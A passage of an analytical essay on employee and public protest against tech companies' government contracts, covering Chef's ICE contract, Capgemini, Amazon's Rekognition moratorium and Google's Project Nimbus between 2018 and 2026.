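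The Army still bought about 10,000 headsets. They don't meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage, according to *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Army Times (2026) reported that the programme had cost nearly $2 billion and that an Army evaluation found the headsets no better than existing equipment.

In February 2025 Microsoft asked to transfer the contract to the defence start-up Anduril. The Army agreed in April and stopped testing and production, according to *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, an entry in the annual report of the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E. An Anduril executive told Breaking Defense that Microsoft had by then delivered every headset on order. The Army has since paid Anduril and another start-up, Rivet, to develop prototypes of a successor.

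Protest almost certainly had no part in Microsoft's departure. The company left six years after the employees' letter, and by then the contract's maximum value had grown more than 40-fold. Neither the testing office nor Breaking Defense mentions the employees. The testing office had little reason to, but the trade press probably would have if anyone involved had thought the protest mattered. The technical failure is also enough to explain the departure. Microsoft even arranged for its Azure cloud to remain the programme's preferred host, which would be odd if it were leaving on principle.

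### Chef and the deleted code

The one clear success among these early campaigns came at a much smaller company. Chef, in Seattle, made software that automatically configures and manages servers, and it had contracts with both ICE and CBP. The dispute took less than a week in September 2019:

- On 17 September, by his own account, former Chef employee Seth Vargo learned of the ICE contract. He had seen an activist's tweet, and he told Motherboard that he then checked online records and spoke to current and former staff.
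- On 19 September Vargo deleted Chef Sugar, a package of open-source code he had written, from his own GitHub page and from RubyGems, the main service for distributing code in the Ruby language. Some customers' systems failed. He offered to restore the package if Chef cancelled the contract, the Daily Dot reported.
- That afternoon chief executive Barry Crist held a meeting for all staff and then emailed them. He had made a "principled decision" to work with government institutions whether or not he agreed with their policies, Crist wrote in *Chef’s Position on Customer Engagement in the Public and Private Sectors* (2019). He said that contract value had nothing to do with it.
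- By the next morning the company had fixed the problem, according to GeekWire. It did so by using older versions of Vargo's code, as The Seattle Globalist's *Seattle tech firm to end ICE contracts after developer deletes code* explains.
- On 23 September Crist reversed himself. In a message published by Chef, he told staff that the company would complete its current contracts with ICE and CBP but not renew them when they expired over the following year. He also promised to give charities a sum equal to Chef's 2019 revenue from the two agencies, and to write a broader ethics policy.

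Crist thanked the employees who had "constructively advocated" for the change. They probably did contribute, but he had heard their arguments for a year and still refused on 19 September. He also had a reason not to credit Vargo, since that would have invited other developers to delete their code. The outage and the public attention it brought were the new factors over the next four days, and at least one of them was very likely necessary for the change.

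The outage ended well before Crist gave in, so he didn't drop the contract to get the code back. More likely, the outage turned an internal disagreement into a public crisis and reminded managers how much their product relied on outside programmers. Chef could also afford to concede, since its year-long ICE contract was worth $95,500, according to Business Insider's *IT automation startup Chef says it will not renew its contract*.

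Unlike a petition, Vargo's protest didn't depend on managers caring what he thought. A petition does no direct harm to a company and works by persuading managers or making them fear what the signers will do next, so it needs a lot of names. Acting alone, Vargo disrupted the service that Chef's customers were paying for. Chef couldn't dismiss him or move him to another team because he had already left. In Hirschman's terms, this was a delayed form of exit, in which he withdrew his past work and explained why.

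But few employees could copy Vargo. Code that engineers write for Microsoft normally belongs to the company, so deleting it would destroy company property. Even Vargo's deletion caused only a brief failure, because copies of open-source code survive and others can usually keep using them. Chef then began changing its systems to make a repeat less likely. The deletion also hurt customers who had nothing to do with ICE.

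Chef's technology chief, Corey Scobie, made a different objection on 20 September. He argued that depriving an agency of good software doesn't change the policies it has to carry out. GeekWire added that bad software can do harm, because CBP's own system couldn't record separated relatives as one family, which made it harder for officials to reunite them. That's a fair point about record-keeping, but it doesn't apply to tools that help an agency find and detain people more efficiently.

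Crist's reversal is also the most direct answer any executive gave to Nadella's argument. On 19 September Crist had taken nearly the same position as Nadella, that a company should serve government institutions through successive administrations. Four days later he wrote that he had hoped political checks and balances would provide a remedy, but that they had not. The case for deferring to elected institutions is weaker if those institutions aren't restraining each other, though Crist may have found this argument more persuasive because his company was in trouble.

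### GitHub and Palantir

In October 2019 Microsoft employees circulated a letter supporting an effort to make GitHub, the code-hosting service Microsoft owns, cancel its contract with ICE, as Bergen and Bass reported in *Microsoft Employees Call for an End to GitHub’s ICE Contract* (2019). The same tactic had already failed to end Microsoft's direct contract with the agency.

Employees at Amazon and Microsoft had also tried to put pressure on ICE through one of its suppliers. By August 2019 they had demanded that their companies stop providing services to Palantir, whose data-analysis software both ICE and the Army use, according to Maldonado. An Amazon spokesperson declined to comment on employee activism. If Amazon had stopped hosting Palantir, it could have disrupted Palantir's work for several agencies. But Palantir could presumably have rented servers elsewhere, and Amazon would have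 been dropping a paying client over what that client's customers did, which might well have made other clients worry about being dropped too.

More recent campaigners have targeted Palantir's customers. A group called Purge Palantir pressures the company from outside, often with workers in other industries who don't want their employers to buy from it, according to In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, published in July 2026. To take hypothetical examples, a hospital or bank can change software suppliers without taking a position on what governments should be able to buy, so these employers may be easier to persuade than Amazon was.

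### The renewed letters of 2026

Technology company employees protested over ICE again in early 2026, after federal immigration officers shot dead two US citizens in Minnesota. By 10 February, more than 1,400 Salesforce employees had signed a letter to Benioff. According to B2B News' *Salesforce staff urge end to ICE deals* (2026), they had read reports that the company was pitching AI to ICE to help it hire 10,000 agents "expeditiously" and vet tip-line submissions. They asked him to halt the bids and publicly oppose the use of masked agents on American streets. Semafor's *Corporate leaders face employee pushback over ICE ties* (2026) reported that employees at Google and Palantir raised similar concerns.

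Benioff had made the dispute worse. At a company event in Las Vegas, he asked international employees to stand and then joked that ICE officers were in the building, according to TechTarget's *Salesforce layoffs continue as high-ranking executives leave*. He reportedly repeated the joke in his keynote. A former Salesforce director told HR Brew (2026) that immigration enforcement was a real risk or fear for some employees, so they took the joke as a signal of power. Anger at Benioff may account for some of the signatures.

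The 2026 demand was easier to meet than the 2018 one in one respect, because a company can stop bidding without breaking a contract. It was harder to dismiss, though, because the work was more closely tied to enforcement. In 2018 Benioff could describe recruiting software for CBP as unconnected to family separation, whereas software to help ICE hire 10,000 agents would directly enable the agency to make more arrests, and vetting tips could affect whom it investigates.

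### Capgemini sells its American unit

The French IT group Capgemini responded much more drastically, by deciding to sell the US subsidiary that worked for ICE. The subsidiary, Capgemini Government Solutions, began a $4.8 million contract on 18 December 2025 to trace people for ICE's deportation officers. On 21 January, the French outlet Observatoire des multinationales revealed that the subsidiary had worked for the agency since at least 2007, according to Payment Expert's *Capgemini’s US company’s ICE contracts lead to its sale* (2026). French lawmakers and the finance minister, Roland Lescure, then pressed Capgemini to explain itself, according to Virginia Business' *French company Capgemini to sell McLean govt unit linked to ICE* (2026). Chief executive Aiman Ezzat said he had only recently learned of the contract, according to Fortune (2026).

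On 1 February, eleven days after the revelation, Capgemini (2026) announced that it would sell the subsidiary. It said that the "customary legal restrictions" on classified US work prevented it from properly controlling the unit. That was probably true, but it can't explain the timing, because the restrictions were not new and the unit had worked for ICE for almost two decades. Press exposure and political criticism in France very likely caused the decision. Companies don't usually change such decisions because of pressure from their home government, and Salesforce's employees had no similar support because their own government was the customer.

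The sale also cost Capgemini little revenue, since the subsidiary brought in only 0.4% of the company's total. ICE accounted for 65.3% of the unit's $34.6 million in unclassified prime contracts over the previous year, according to Washington Technology's *Capgemini to sell U.S. government unit over ICE work* (2026), so dropping that agency alone would have left the unit with little business.

Capgemini completed the sale on 30 September 2026. The buyer, ITC Federal, already provides digital services to US homeland security and defence agencies, according to Yaktu's *Capgemini va céder sa filiale américaine après la polémique* (2026). Capgemini has left the business entirely, which Google did not do when it let its Maven contract expire. But because Capgemini sold the subsidiary instead of closing it, ICE probably didn't have to look for a new supplier.

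## Facial recognition sales to police, 2018 to 2026

Companies that sell facial recognition to police can't say their product has little to do with arrests, as Microsoft and Salesforce could about their office software, because its purpose is to identify people. Amazon nevertheless kept selling it through two years of protest, then halted sales 16 days after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, although facial recognition played no part in the murder.

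### What the police bought

In 2016, Amazon released Rekognition, an image-analysis service that runs on its cloud. A police force uploads its mugshots to the service. The software compares a new photo with them and returns the most similar faces, each with a confidence score. Officers decide whether to follow up a match.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used public records requests to find out who was buying Amazon's facial recognition software. According to the ACLU's *Amazon Teams Up With Government to Deploy Dangerous New Facial Recognition Technology*, published in May 2018, the sheriff of Washington County, Oregon, and the city of Orlando, Florida, both became customers in 2017. Washington County had a database of at least 300,000 mugshots and an app that let deputies search it from their phones. Orlando was trying a more intrusive use, searching live footage from cameras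 around the city for "people of interest". Amazon gave Orlando free consulting and advised Washington County on how to use the product. Neither place could produce records showing that residents had a chance to discuss the purchase.

### Gender Shades and the dispute over accuracy

Three months before the ACLU published those records, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested how accurately three commercial products classified faces as male or female. Joy Buolamwini worked at MIT and Timnit Gebru at Microsoft, which made one of the products. They collected photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries because two existing test sets consisted mostly of light-skinned people (about 80% and 86%). A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped into lighter and darker.

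The products misclassified these shares of each group:

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ (China) | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A buyer who saw only the overall error rates, which ranged from 6% to 12%, would not have known that the products made more errors on darker-skinned women. Differences in photo quality between countries don't seem to explain this gap, because among the South African members of parliament alone, Microsoft's product misclassified 24% of darker-skinned women and nobody else.

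Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The three companies named in the first study had all released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon's Rekognition misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women, close to the original rates for IBM and Face++. Public naming probably pushed the first three companies to improve, but nobody had tested Amazon earlier, so it may have been improving too.

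The audits changed the products but did not stop the companies from offering them. A company can address a complaint about accuracy by improving its product. But the ACLU's main complaint was that police could use Rekognition to track protesters or immigrants, and a more accurate product makes that easier.

Matt Wood, who ran AI at Amazon's cloud division, called the research misleading in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He objected mainly that guessing someone's sex and matching a face to a mugshot are separate functions built on different technology, so errors in one are little evidence of errors in the other. This was a fair point, and Buolamwini and Gebru had asked for further work on recognition. But *Amazon Exec Defends Facial Recognition Sales to Law Enforcement* (Boghani, 2020) reported that a federal study in 2019 did test recognition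 and found that many of the American algorithms misidentified women and people of colour more often. The study didn't test Amazon's algorithm. Wood had explained that Rekognition couldn't be downloaded for testing outside Amazon's cloud.

Wood also objected that the researchers had used an outdated version, since Amazon had made large improvements in November 2018. The product on sale when he wrote may well have been better. But police had been using Rekognition since 2017, so the older version matters for judging what Amazon had already sold them.

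Wood's point about confidence scores was stronger. Amazon advised police to disregard any match scoring below 99%, and Wood said Amazon's own test at that setting had produced no false matches against a million images. Thresholds can change results a great deal. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women when it counted only results above 99% confidence, while the follow-up audit, which counted every result, put it at about 17%. But police could ignore the 99% threshold because Amazon only recommended it. Amazon also disputed an ACLU test in which Rekognition matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots, according to Vanian (2020), in *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*.

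### Two years of pressure on Amazon

In June 2018, more than 100 Amazon employees, including senior engineers, sent chief executive Jeff Bezos a letter asking him to stop selling facial recognition to law enforcement, Business Insider reported. The letter also asked Amazon to stop hosting Palantir. A group of 19 shareholders wrote to him as well, according to *Amazon Employees Want Jeff Bezos to Stop Selling Rekognition to Law Enforcement* (Gray, 2018). Campaigners then took a petition with over 150,000 signatures and a letter from nearly 70 organisations to the company's headquarters, according to the ACLU's *Over 150,000 People Tell Amazon*.

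By October, more than 450 employees had signed, according to an anonymous colleague. About nine times as many had signed Google's letter over Maven.

Amazon kept looking for customers and met ICE in the summer of 2018 to pitch Rekognition, according to BuzzFeed News' *Amazon Execs Addressed Concerns About Amazon Rekognition And ICE*. BuzzFeed News also published a transcript of a staff meeting that November, where an employee asked what the company was doing about the concerns over Rekognition. Bezos passed the question to Andy Jassy, the head of the cloud division. Jassy said Amazon felt "really great and really strongly" about the product's value to customers, inside and outside law enforcement. He said Amazon would cut off anyone who used it to violate people's constitutional rights, and that it was often government's job to set further rules. One employee told BuzzFeed News that it was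 hard to trust a safeguard that Amazon would apply only after the harm was done.

In early 2019 dozens of AI researchers, including former Amazon principal scientist Anima Anandkumar, asked Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to law enforcement. The ACLU and 85 other groups made a similar demand of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and in May Amazon's shareholders voted down two proposals on the subject. Jassy had not changed his position when he spoke to PBS that September, in an interview Boghani reported in February 2020. He said Amazon would sell facial recognition to any foreign government that US law allowed it to deal with, and that it had received no report of police misuse in two and a half years.

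The lack of reports is weak evidence that police weren't misusing the product, because people often don't know that police have used facial recognition on them. Boghani describes a Florida man facing drug charges whose arrest report didn't mention facial recognition. He found out that police had used it only when he questioned the detectives under oath.

Amazon made one small concession after the ACLU complained. It removed its website's suggestion that police could use Rekognition with body cameras, though the ACLU found that Amazon's policies still allowed this.

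### The week of June 2020

After George Floyd died on 25 May 2020, protests against police violence and racism spread across the United States. Three companies then announced, within four days of each other, that they would halt facial recognition sales to police.

IBM went first, on 8 June 2020. Chief executive Arvind Krishna wrote to Congress that the company "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software", in a letter reproduced in *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*. The withdrawal applied to every customer, not just the police, and Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020) described it in similar terms. But the commitment covered only "general purpose" software, not systems that IBM might build for a particular client. Krishna opposed using any company's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling, but recommended body cameras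 and "modern data analytics techniques" to make policing more transparent.

Two days later Amazon announced "a one-year moratorium on police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology". Its two-paragraph statement didn't define police use. Amazon said it would keep supplying organisations that look for missing children and trafficking victims, including Marinus Analytics. Marinus sells tools to law enforcement, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon pauses sale of facial biometrics to police*, so some police use of the technology could continue through Marinus.

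Microsoft followed on 11 June 2020, when its president, Brad Smith, said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments "until we have a national law in place grounded in human rights", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). He added that Microsoft had no such customers at the time. The pledge therefore ended no contract, and it didn't cover police in other countries.

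It also didn't cover federal agencies. When an interviewer asked Smith the following week about selling to federal law enforcement, he said only that Microsoft had no such customers for the product and wouldn't allow uses that put fundamental rights at risk, according to FedScoop's *Microsoft president won’t commit to moratorium on sale of facial recognition*. The ACLU had just released emails showing that Microsoft tried to sell the technology to the Drug Enforcement Administration between September 2017 and December 2018. The agency tested it but hadn't bought it as of November 2018 because of criticism of the FBI's use of similar tools.

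Even this limited pledge carried some risk for Microsoft. Richard Grenell, who had recently been acting director of national intelligence, tweeted that the government should bar the company from federal contracts, and President Trump retweeted him.

### Why the companies acted then

The protests almost certainly determined the timing. If there had been an even chance without them that at least one of the three companies would announce a halt within two years, the chance of the first announcement falling in the two weeks after Floyd's death would have been only about 1%. Krishna also named Floyd in his letter, and Smith said that the moment called on Microsoft "to listen more". Amazon did not explain its timing (Pisani, 2020, *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year*).

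The earlier research and campaigning can't explain the timing, since Amazon had withstood both for two years. But they probably explain why the companies gave up facial recognition rather than one of the many other technologies sold to police, some of which Krishna's letter even recommended. By 2020, facial recognition was the product that researchers had publicly linked to racial bias and that campaigners had spent two years asking companies to withdraw. That made it an obvious choice for a company that wanted to respond to the protests with more than a statement. The ACLU (2020) complained that it "took two years for Amazon to get to this point". The ACLU had reason to emphasise its own campaign, but without that campaign the protests could easily have led to no change in sales.

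Amazon's explanation was that Congress appeared ready to regulate the technology and might be able to do so within a year. The timing fits, since Democrats had just introduced a police reform bill that would limit federal officers' use of facial recognition and ban its use with body cameras, according to a news report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. But the bill was a response to the protests, so it's better seen as one way the protests affected Amazon than as a separate explanation. Jassy had also been calling for federal rules since at least 2018 without suspending sales.

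Amazon and Microsoft may also have hoped to influence the law. Activists wanted bans, while Smith wanted Congress to go beyond "permit it or ban it". He recommended using a law Washington State had passed in March as a model. It required police to get a warrant except in emergencies and suppliers to allow testing. A company that pauses sales and asks for regulation is in a better position to argue for rules that would let it start selling again.

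Amazon had little money at stake. Washington County paid about $700 to upload its first large batch of photos and then about $7 a month for all its searches, according to the Daily Herald. A thousand agencies paying that monthly rate would have brought Amazon $84,000 a year. Larger forces would presumably have paid more, but it's hard to see police searches mattering to Amazon's finances in 2020. Low revenue can't explain why Amazon stopped when it did, because revenue had always been low. It also makes Amazon's refusal to stop during the previous two years more puzzling. Perhaps Amazon expected the market to grow, or didn't want to encourage demands that it control what its other cloud customers did. But once the protests had made continuing more damaging, the company had little to lose by stopping.

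IBM's announcement probably added to the pressure on Amazon and Microsoft, because when one large company leaves a market on grounds of racial justice, its competitors have to explain why they are staying. Both made their announcements after IBM, which fits this explanation, but they could have been planning them already.

Employee pressure was probably a minor cause. The best-known staff letter was two years old, and managers had publicly rejected its demand. The 2018 letter helped keep attention on the issue, and employees may have renewed their objections privately after Floyd's death, but the evidence for employee influence is much weaker than it was for Maven.

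### How long the halts lasted

Amazon's moratorium outlasted the wave of protest. On 18 May 2021, with no federal law in place, the company extended it indefinitely, according to the ACLU of Washington (2021). This is some evidence against the view that Amazon was only waiting for the attention to fade, since it could have let the one-year moratorium expire and resumed sales. But the extension also required little of Amazon, and resuming sales would have brought the critics back.

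The moratorium was narrower than it had sounded. The FBI later confirmed that it was using Rekognition, and Amazon replied that the halt had only ever applied to police forces conducting criminal investigations, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*. The 2020 announcement contained no such limit, and most readers would have assumed that "police use" included the FBI. Amazon has a partial defence, because Rekognition can analyse more than faces, so an agency could use it without identifying anyone. But outsiders can't easily tell whether Amazon has kept its promise if Amazon alone decides what the promise covered.

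Microsoft's pledge has a similar weakness, because an internal committee decides which customers may buy facial recognition, and in 2020 the company declined to publish the committee's criteria. In April 2019, Microsoft said it had refused to install the technology in one agency's police cars and body cameras because of human rights concerns, but had agreed to sell it to an American prison. So it had turned down some police work more than a year before Floyd's death, without a mass protest to prompt it.

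### The suppliers that stayed

The halts had little effect on police access to facial recognition. Of the three companies, only Amazon is known to have had American police customers for the technology when it announced its halt. *Tech Giants Face Off With Police* noted at the time that other companies were still serving police. Some forces already searched state or FBI databases with systems built by the specialist contractors Cognitec, IDEMIA and NEC. Clearview AI had told *The New York Times* that more than 600 law enforcement agencies were using its app.

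Amazon's departure removed an unusually cheap product that needed almost no equipment, which may have mattered to small forces like Washington County's. Larger forces could easily switch to another product. When Smith announced Microsoft's pledge, he warned that if responsible companies left the market to those "not prepared to make a stand", the result wouldn't necessarily serve Black Americans, and he asked Congress to act.

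## Project Nimbus and how companies adapted to protest, 2021 to 2025

In 2021, Amazon and Google won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with the Israeli government. The terms reportedly forbid either company to cut off the customer, so Amazon has much less freedom to leave the contract than it had to halt its facial recognition sales to police, which took only a two-paragraph statement. Employees campaigned against Nimbus for years, but Google kept the contract and dismissed dozens of them.

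### What Google knew before it signed

Under Nimbus, Israeli ministries, security services and army units can use Google's and Amazon's AI tools and move their data to the companies' servers, including those in data centres the companies built in Israel. According to Breese, training materials that leaked in 2022 listed face detection, object tracking and "sentiment analysis" among the Google tools available to Israeli state bodies.

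*Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (The Intercept, 2025) cites a confidential report on the deal, written by Google's cloud division in January 2021 and later obtained by reporters. The division estimated that an Israeli data centre could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, from the army and from private customers such as banks. That is about 66 times as much per month as Google expected from its first Maven contract.

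The same report warned that Israel could use Google's services in human rights violations, including in the West Bank, and that Google would have "very limited visibility" into what its customer was doing. Google's lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants all contributed to the human rights warning, according to a New York Times article republished by Deccan Herald. The consultancy Business for Social Responsibility advised Google to withhold AI tools from the Israeli military. Google apparently didn't follow this advice, since Israel's Defence Ministry had access to Google's full set of AI tools by 2022.

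The people Google asked to vet the contract raised some of the protesters' main objections before the company signed, when it could still have withdrawn without breaking an agreement. But the bid was code-named Selenite, and most of the employees who later objected probably hadn't heard of it.

### Terms that close off the Maven option

Google left Maven by letting an 18-month contract run out. Nimbus runs for an initial seven years, but Israel can extend it to as many as 23, and Google would find it hard to leave, according to a second internal report that The Intercept obtained. Google may therefore not be able to decline a renewal until the 2040s.

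In October 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian reported further restrictions in leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, including a final version of the contract (The Wire republished the report). The companies may not suspend Israel's access or restrict how it uses their products, even if Israel breaches their terms of service or they change their policies. If they did, they would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. The contract therefore prohibits two outcomes on the scale, cancellation and narrowing, and a new policy wouldn't apply to Nimbus. Google could still break the contract and pay the penalties, but their size isn't public.

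Israeli officials wrote these terms, so strictly speaking they are the customer's adaptation to protest, not the companies'. The officials feared that a foreign court, or a company under pressure from employees or shareholders, might cut off the service. The published extracts don't mention Maven, but it was the obvious precedent and less than three years old. Google and Amazon reportedly beat Microsoft to the contract partly because they were willing to accept the terms. A supplier can therefore gain an advantage over competitors by giving up its right to withdraw.

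There is a reasonable case for guaranteeing that civilian services won't be cut off, since no government would want to keep its tax or health records with a foreign supplier that might block access after a staff petition. But Nimbus gives the army the same guarantee. Google's consultants had proposed treating the military differently.

The documents also describe a duty to signal Israel secretly, under the heading "special compensation". If a foreign court ordered Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and barred it from telling Israel, the company would have to make a payment within 24 hours. The amount would match the country's telephone code, so it would be 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) and 3,900 for Italy (+39). If even that signal would breach the order, the company would pay 100,000 shekels. Former US prosecutors told The Guardian that this could violate the companies'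 duty to keep a subpoena secret. Israeli officials had also noted that their demands "might collide" with US law.

Google called the accusations false and said that a request for proposals "does not reflect a final contract", according to Android Authority's *Google calls allegations of 'secret code' in international cloud services deal 'absurd'* (2025). But reporters had the finished contract as well as the tender, and Google declined to say which demands it had accepted. Amazon said it had no processes for getting round its confidentiality obligations. Both companies mainly denied that they would break the law, which is different from denying that the clause exists, and it probably does. Neither company would say whether it had ever sent such a payment, and the leaked documents don't show that either did.

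### Google's description of the contract

Google has consistently played down the military side of Nimbus. The table compares the company's public statements with the internal reports above and with the Israeli contract documents in The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024).

| Google's public position | What the documents show |
|---|---|
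| Nimbus is "not directed at" sensitive, classified or military work "relevant to weapons or intelligence services" | Google expected unclassified work for the Defence Ministry and Shin Bet, the internal security service. A separate contract, Natrolite, was to cover classified work |
| The ministries "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy" | The only terms of service that apply are an "adjusted" version, which Israel keeps confidential |
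| The acceptable use policy forbids customers to violate other people's legal rights | Google's staff treated the policy as a rule about harmful content, such as viruses, and expected any conflict over terms to go in Israel's favour |

Google can defend the statement about military work, because "directed at" describes the contract's main purpose and an army has plenty of unclassified data unrelated to weapons. The statement about its terms of service is much harder to defend. Google's spokesperson gave that statement to *Wired* and *Time* in 2024 with a link to the standard public terms, which forbid uses that can cause death or serious harm.

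Google gave employees the same answer at a staff meeting in October 2024, when someone asked Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, how the company made sure that Nimbus complied with its AI Principles. Walker replied that everything on Google's public cloud was subject to the acceptable use policy and terms of service. Google could have told the protesters that the contract left it no choice, which would have been a strong reply to any demand to narrow the contract. It may have avoided saying so because it would have had to admit that it couldn't enforce its own principles.

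There is good evidence that the Israeli military uses Nimbus. Several Israeli security sources told +972 that the army had extensively used the infrastructure built under the contract, and an army computing commander said that the companies' cloud and AI services had given it "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza. *Israel's leading arms makers required to use Google & Amazon cloud services* (Biddle, 2024) reported that the country's main weapons firms also had to buy cloud services from the two companies. None of this establishes that a particular Google product contributed to a particular strike.

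The Israeli army moved 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud to track Palestinians with facial recognition, according to Guardian documents summarised in Perspektif's *İsrail’in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon’un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* (2026). The army had also told Amazon about this use, according to Sigmalive's *Πώς ο ισραηλινός στρατός χρησιμοποιεί την τεχνολογία της Amazon* (2026). A year earlier, an Amazon spokesperson had said that the company doesn't "have visibility into" its customers' workloads. Amazon may not be able to monitor those workloads, but it can still learn about a use from the customer. Amazon's moratorium on facial recognition didn't apply to the army because it covered only the police.

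### The petition, the sit-ins and the dismissals

The campaign began too late to influence the signing of the contract. A Google employee named Skaf later alleged in a lawsuit that she had asked around the time of the award whether Nimbus was consistent with the AI Principles, and that Google "informally flagged" her. She signed a "drop Nimbus" petition in October 2021, months after Google had won the contract, according to Reason's *Retaliation Lawsuit Against Google by Ex-Employee Who Engaged in Anti-Israel Protests* (2026). Campaigners rallied outside the companies' offices in 2022 and again after the war in Gaza began, but by December 2023 the petition had only about 1,100 signatures from both companies combined. More than 4,000 people at Google alone had signed the Maven letter.

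On 16 April 2024 the campaign, No Tech for Apartheid, turned to sit-ins at Google's offices in New York, Seattle and Sunnyvale, California. In Sunnyvale, more than a dozen employees went to the floor where Google Cloud's chief, Thomas Kurian, had his office. According to a judge's account in Legal Newsline, a small group entered the empty office and taped up a banner telling him to drop Nimbus. Google's internal report had named Kurian as the person who would approve the contract. Police arrested at least nine protesters across the country after about ten hours.

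Google fired at least 28 employees the next day and about 20 more the following week, according to National Review. The campaign put the total at about 50, which Google declined to confirm. A spokesperson told the trade publication ESG Dive that everyone fired was "directly and definitively involved in disruption inside our buildings", and that the protesters had made colleagues feel threatened, as HR Dive reported. Many employers would discipline people who occupied an executive's office, but dismissals on this scale also removed many of the campaign's most committed members at once. Hirschman worried that such people tend to be the first to leave an unhappy organisation.

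Dissent continued after the dismissals. *Time* magazine reported in August 2024 that nearly 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter that May asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations. Google replied to *Time* with its standard statement about ministries that comply with its terms.

The dismissed workers have gone to both the labour board and the courts. A charge filed with the board sought to get about 50 workers their jobs back, according to Quartz's *Fired Google workers ousted over Israeli contract protests file complaint*. The board has not published a ruling, and the docket, NLRB's *Google, LLC* (2024), lists the case as open, with no entries after the charge.

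The courts have been somewhat more helpful. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to punish people for opposing discrimination at work, and the protesters' demands at the sit-in included action on the harassment of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim employees. Google argued that the protesters' conduct was unreasonable given the company's interest in "a harmonious and efficient operation". In September 2025 Judge Beth Labson Freeman let a group of former employees proceed with their Title VII claim, according to HR Dive. She held that the case needed more facts, so she hasn't decided whether Google retaliated. In July 2026 another federal judge let part of Skaf's lawsuit go ahead.

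Workers who had demanded only the end of Nimbus would probably have had no such claim. Organisers therefore have a legal reason to combine demands about a contract with demands about how the company treats its staff, if they sincerely hold both. Winning in court could get the workers compensation or their jobs back, but it wouldn't end the contract.

### Limits on internal discussion

Google had started restricting debate before the sit-ins. On 12 October 2023, five days after Hamas attacked Israel, the team that moderates its internal forums advised employees to "avoid discussing the events unfolding in Israel/Palestine", apart from supporting colleagues. Skaf alleges that the moderators left up a message saying "Israel will prevail" because it predated 12 October. When she posted a Palestinian flag with the matching slogan, they removed it as "disruptive" and temporarily banned her from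 the platform.

Her account, which no court has yet tested, also includes facts that support Google's concern. Some colleagues accused her of supporting terrorists, and the Daily Wire, an American news site, published screenshots of her internal posts with her name. A company could reasonably want to prevent that. But Google also restricted discussion of its own business. In March 2024 Skaf could still post a question about cancelling Nimbus, but in 2025 a manager refused to let Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer, discuss the contract at a team meeting. Liguori told Breese that Google also deleted links she had shared to articles about Nimbus if they contained the word "genocide", citing a ban on "aggressive language".

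In 2018, by contrast, Google had invited all staff to meetings about Maven, and the petition spread quickly partly because people were discussing it openly. The later limits, whatever Google's motive, made it harder for employees who objected to Nimbus to find one another.

### The end of the weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the section of its AI Principles headed "AI applications we will not pursue", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025). That section had contained the 2018 pledges on weapons and surveillance.

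Google explained the new principles in a blog post, *Responsible AI*, which doesn't mention the deletion. Its reasons were that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies now had their own frameworks, and that democracies should lead in a global competition for AI. Google wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that "supports national security". It promised to remain consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to assess whether each project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks.

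Only the argument about competition between countries really explains why Google would drop a ban on weapons, since a company can sell a general-purpose product and still forbid particular uses, as Google's own cloud terms do. The timing also suggests that Google wanted more government work, though timing alone proves little. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration.

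Protest was probably not the main reason Google dropped its rule against weapons in February 2025, but the change weakened the protesters' position. Both Skaf in 2021 and the employee who questioned Walker in 2024 had judged Nimbus by Google's published promises. Employees could now still appeal to human rights, but no longer to a rule against weapons. Google also said it would consider whether a project needs custom development or uses widely available technology. This favours contracts like Nimbus, which Google describes as ordinary commercial cloud services, much as Microsoft once described its software for ICE.

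### Whether the campaign changed anything

The campaign didn't change the contract. Google's spokespeople said so in 2024 and again in 2025, when they told reporters that "nothing has changed" about Nimbus.

It did have smaller effects. Pressure from Liguori and others apparently led a Google executive to tell UK staff in November 2026 that the company wouldn't enforce a lifetime ban on criticism by former employees, according to Breese. The dispute also kept reporters interested in Nimbus, and the documents leaked to them could matter in court. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, an international lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that a lawsuit might depend on whether Google "knew or should have known" that its software could contribute to serious abuses. The 2021 report would help a plaintiff prove this, although it's uncertain whether US courts would hear such a case.

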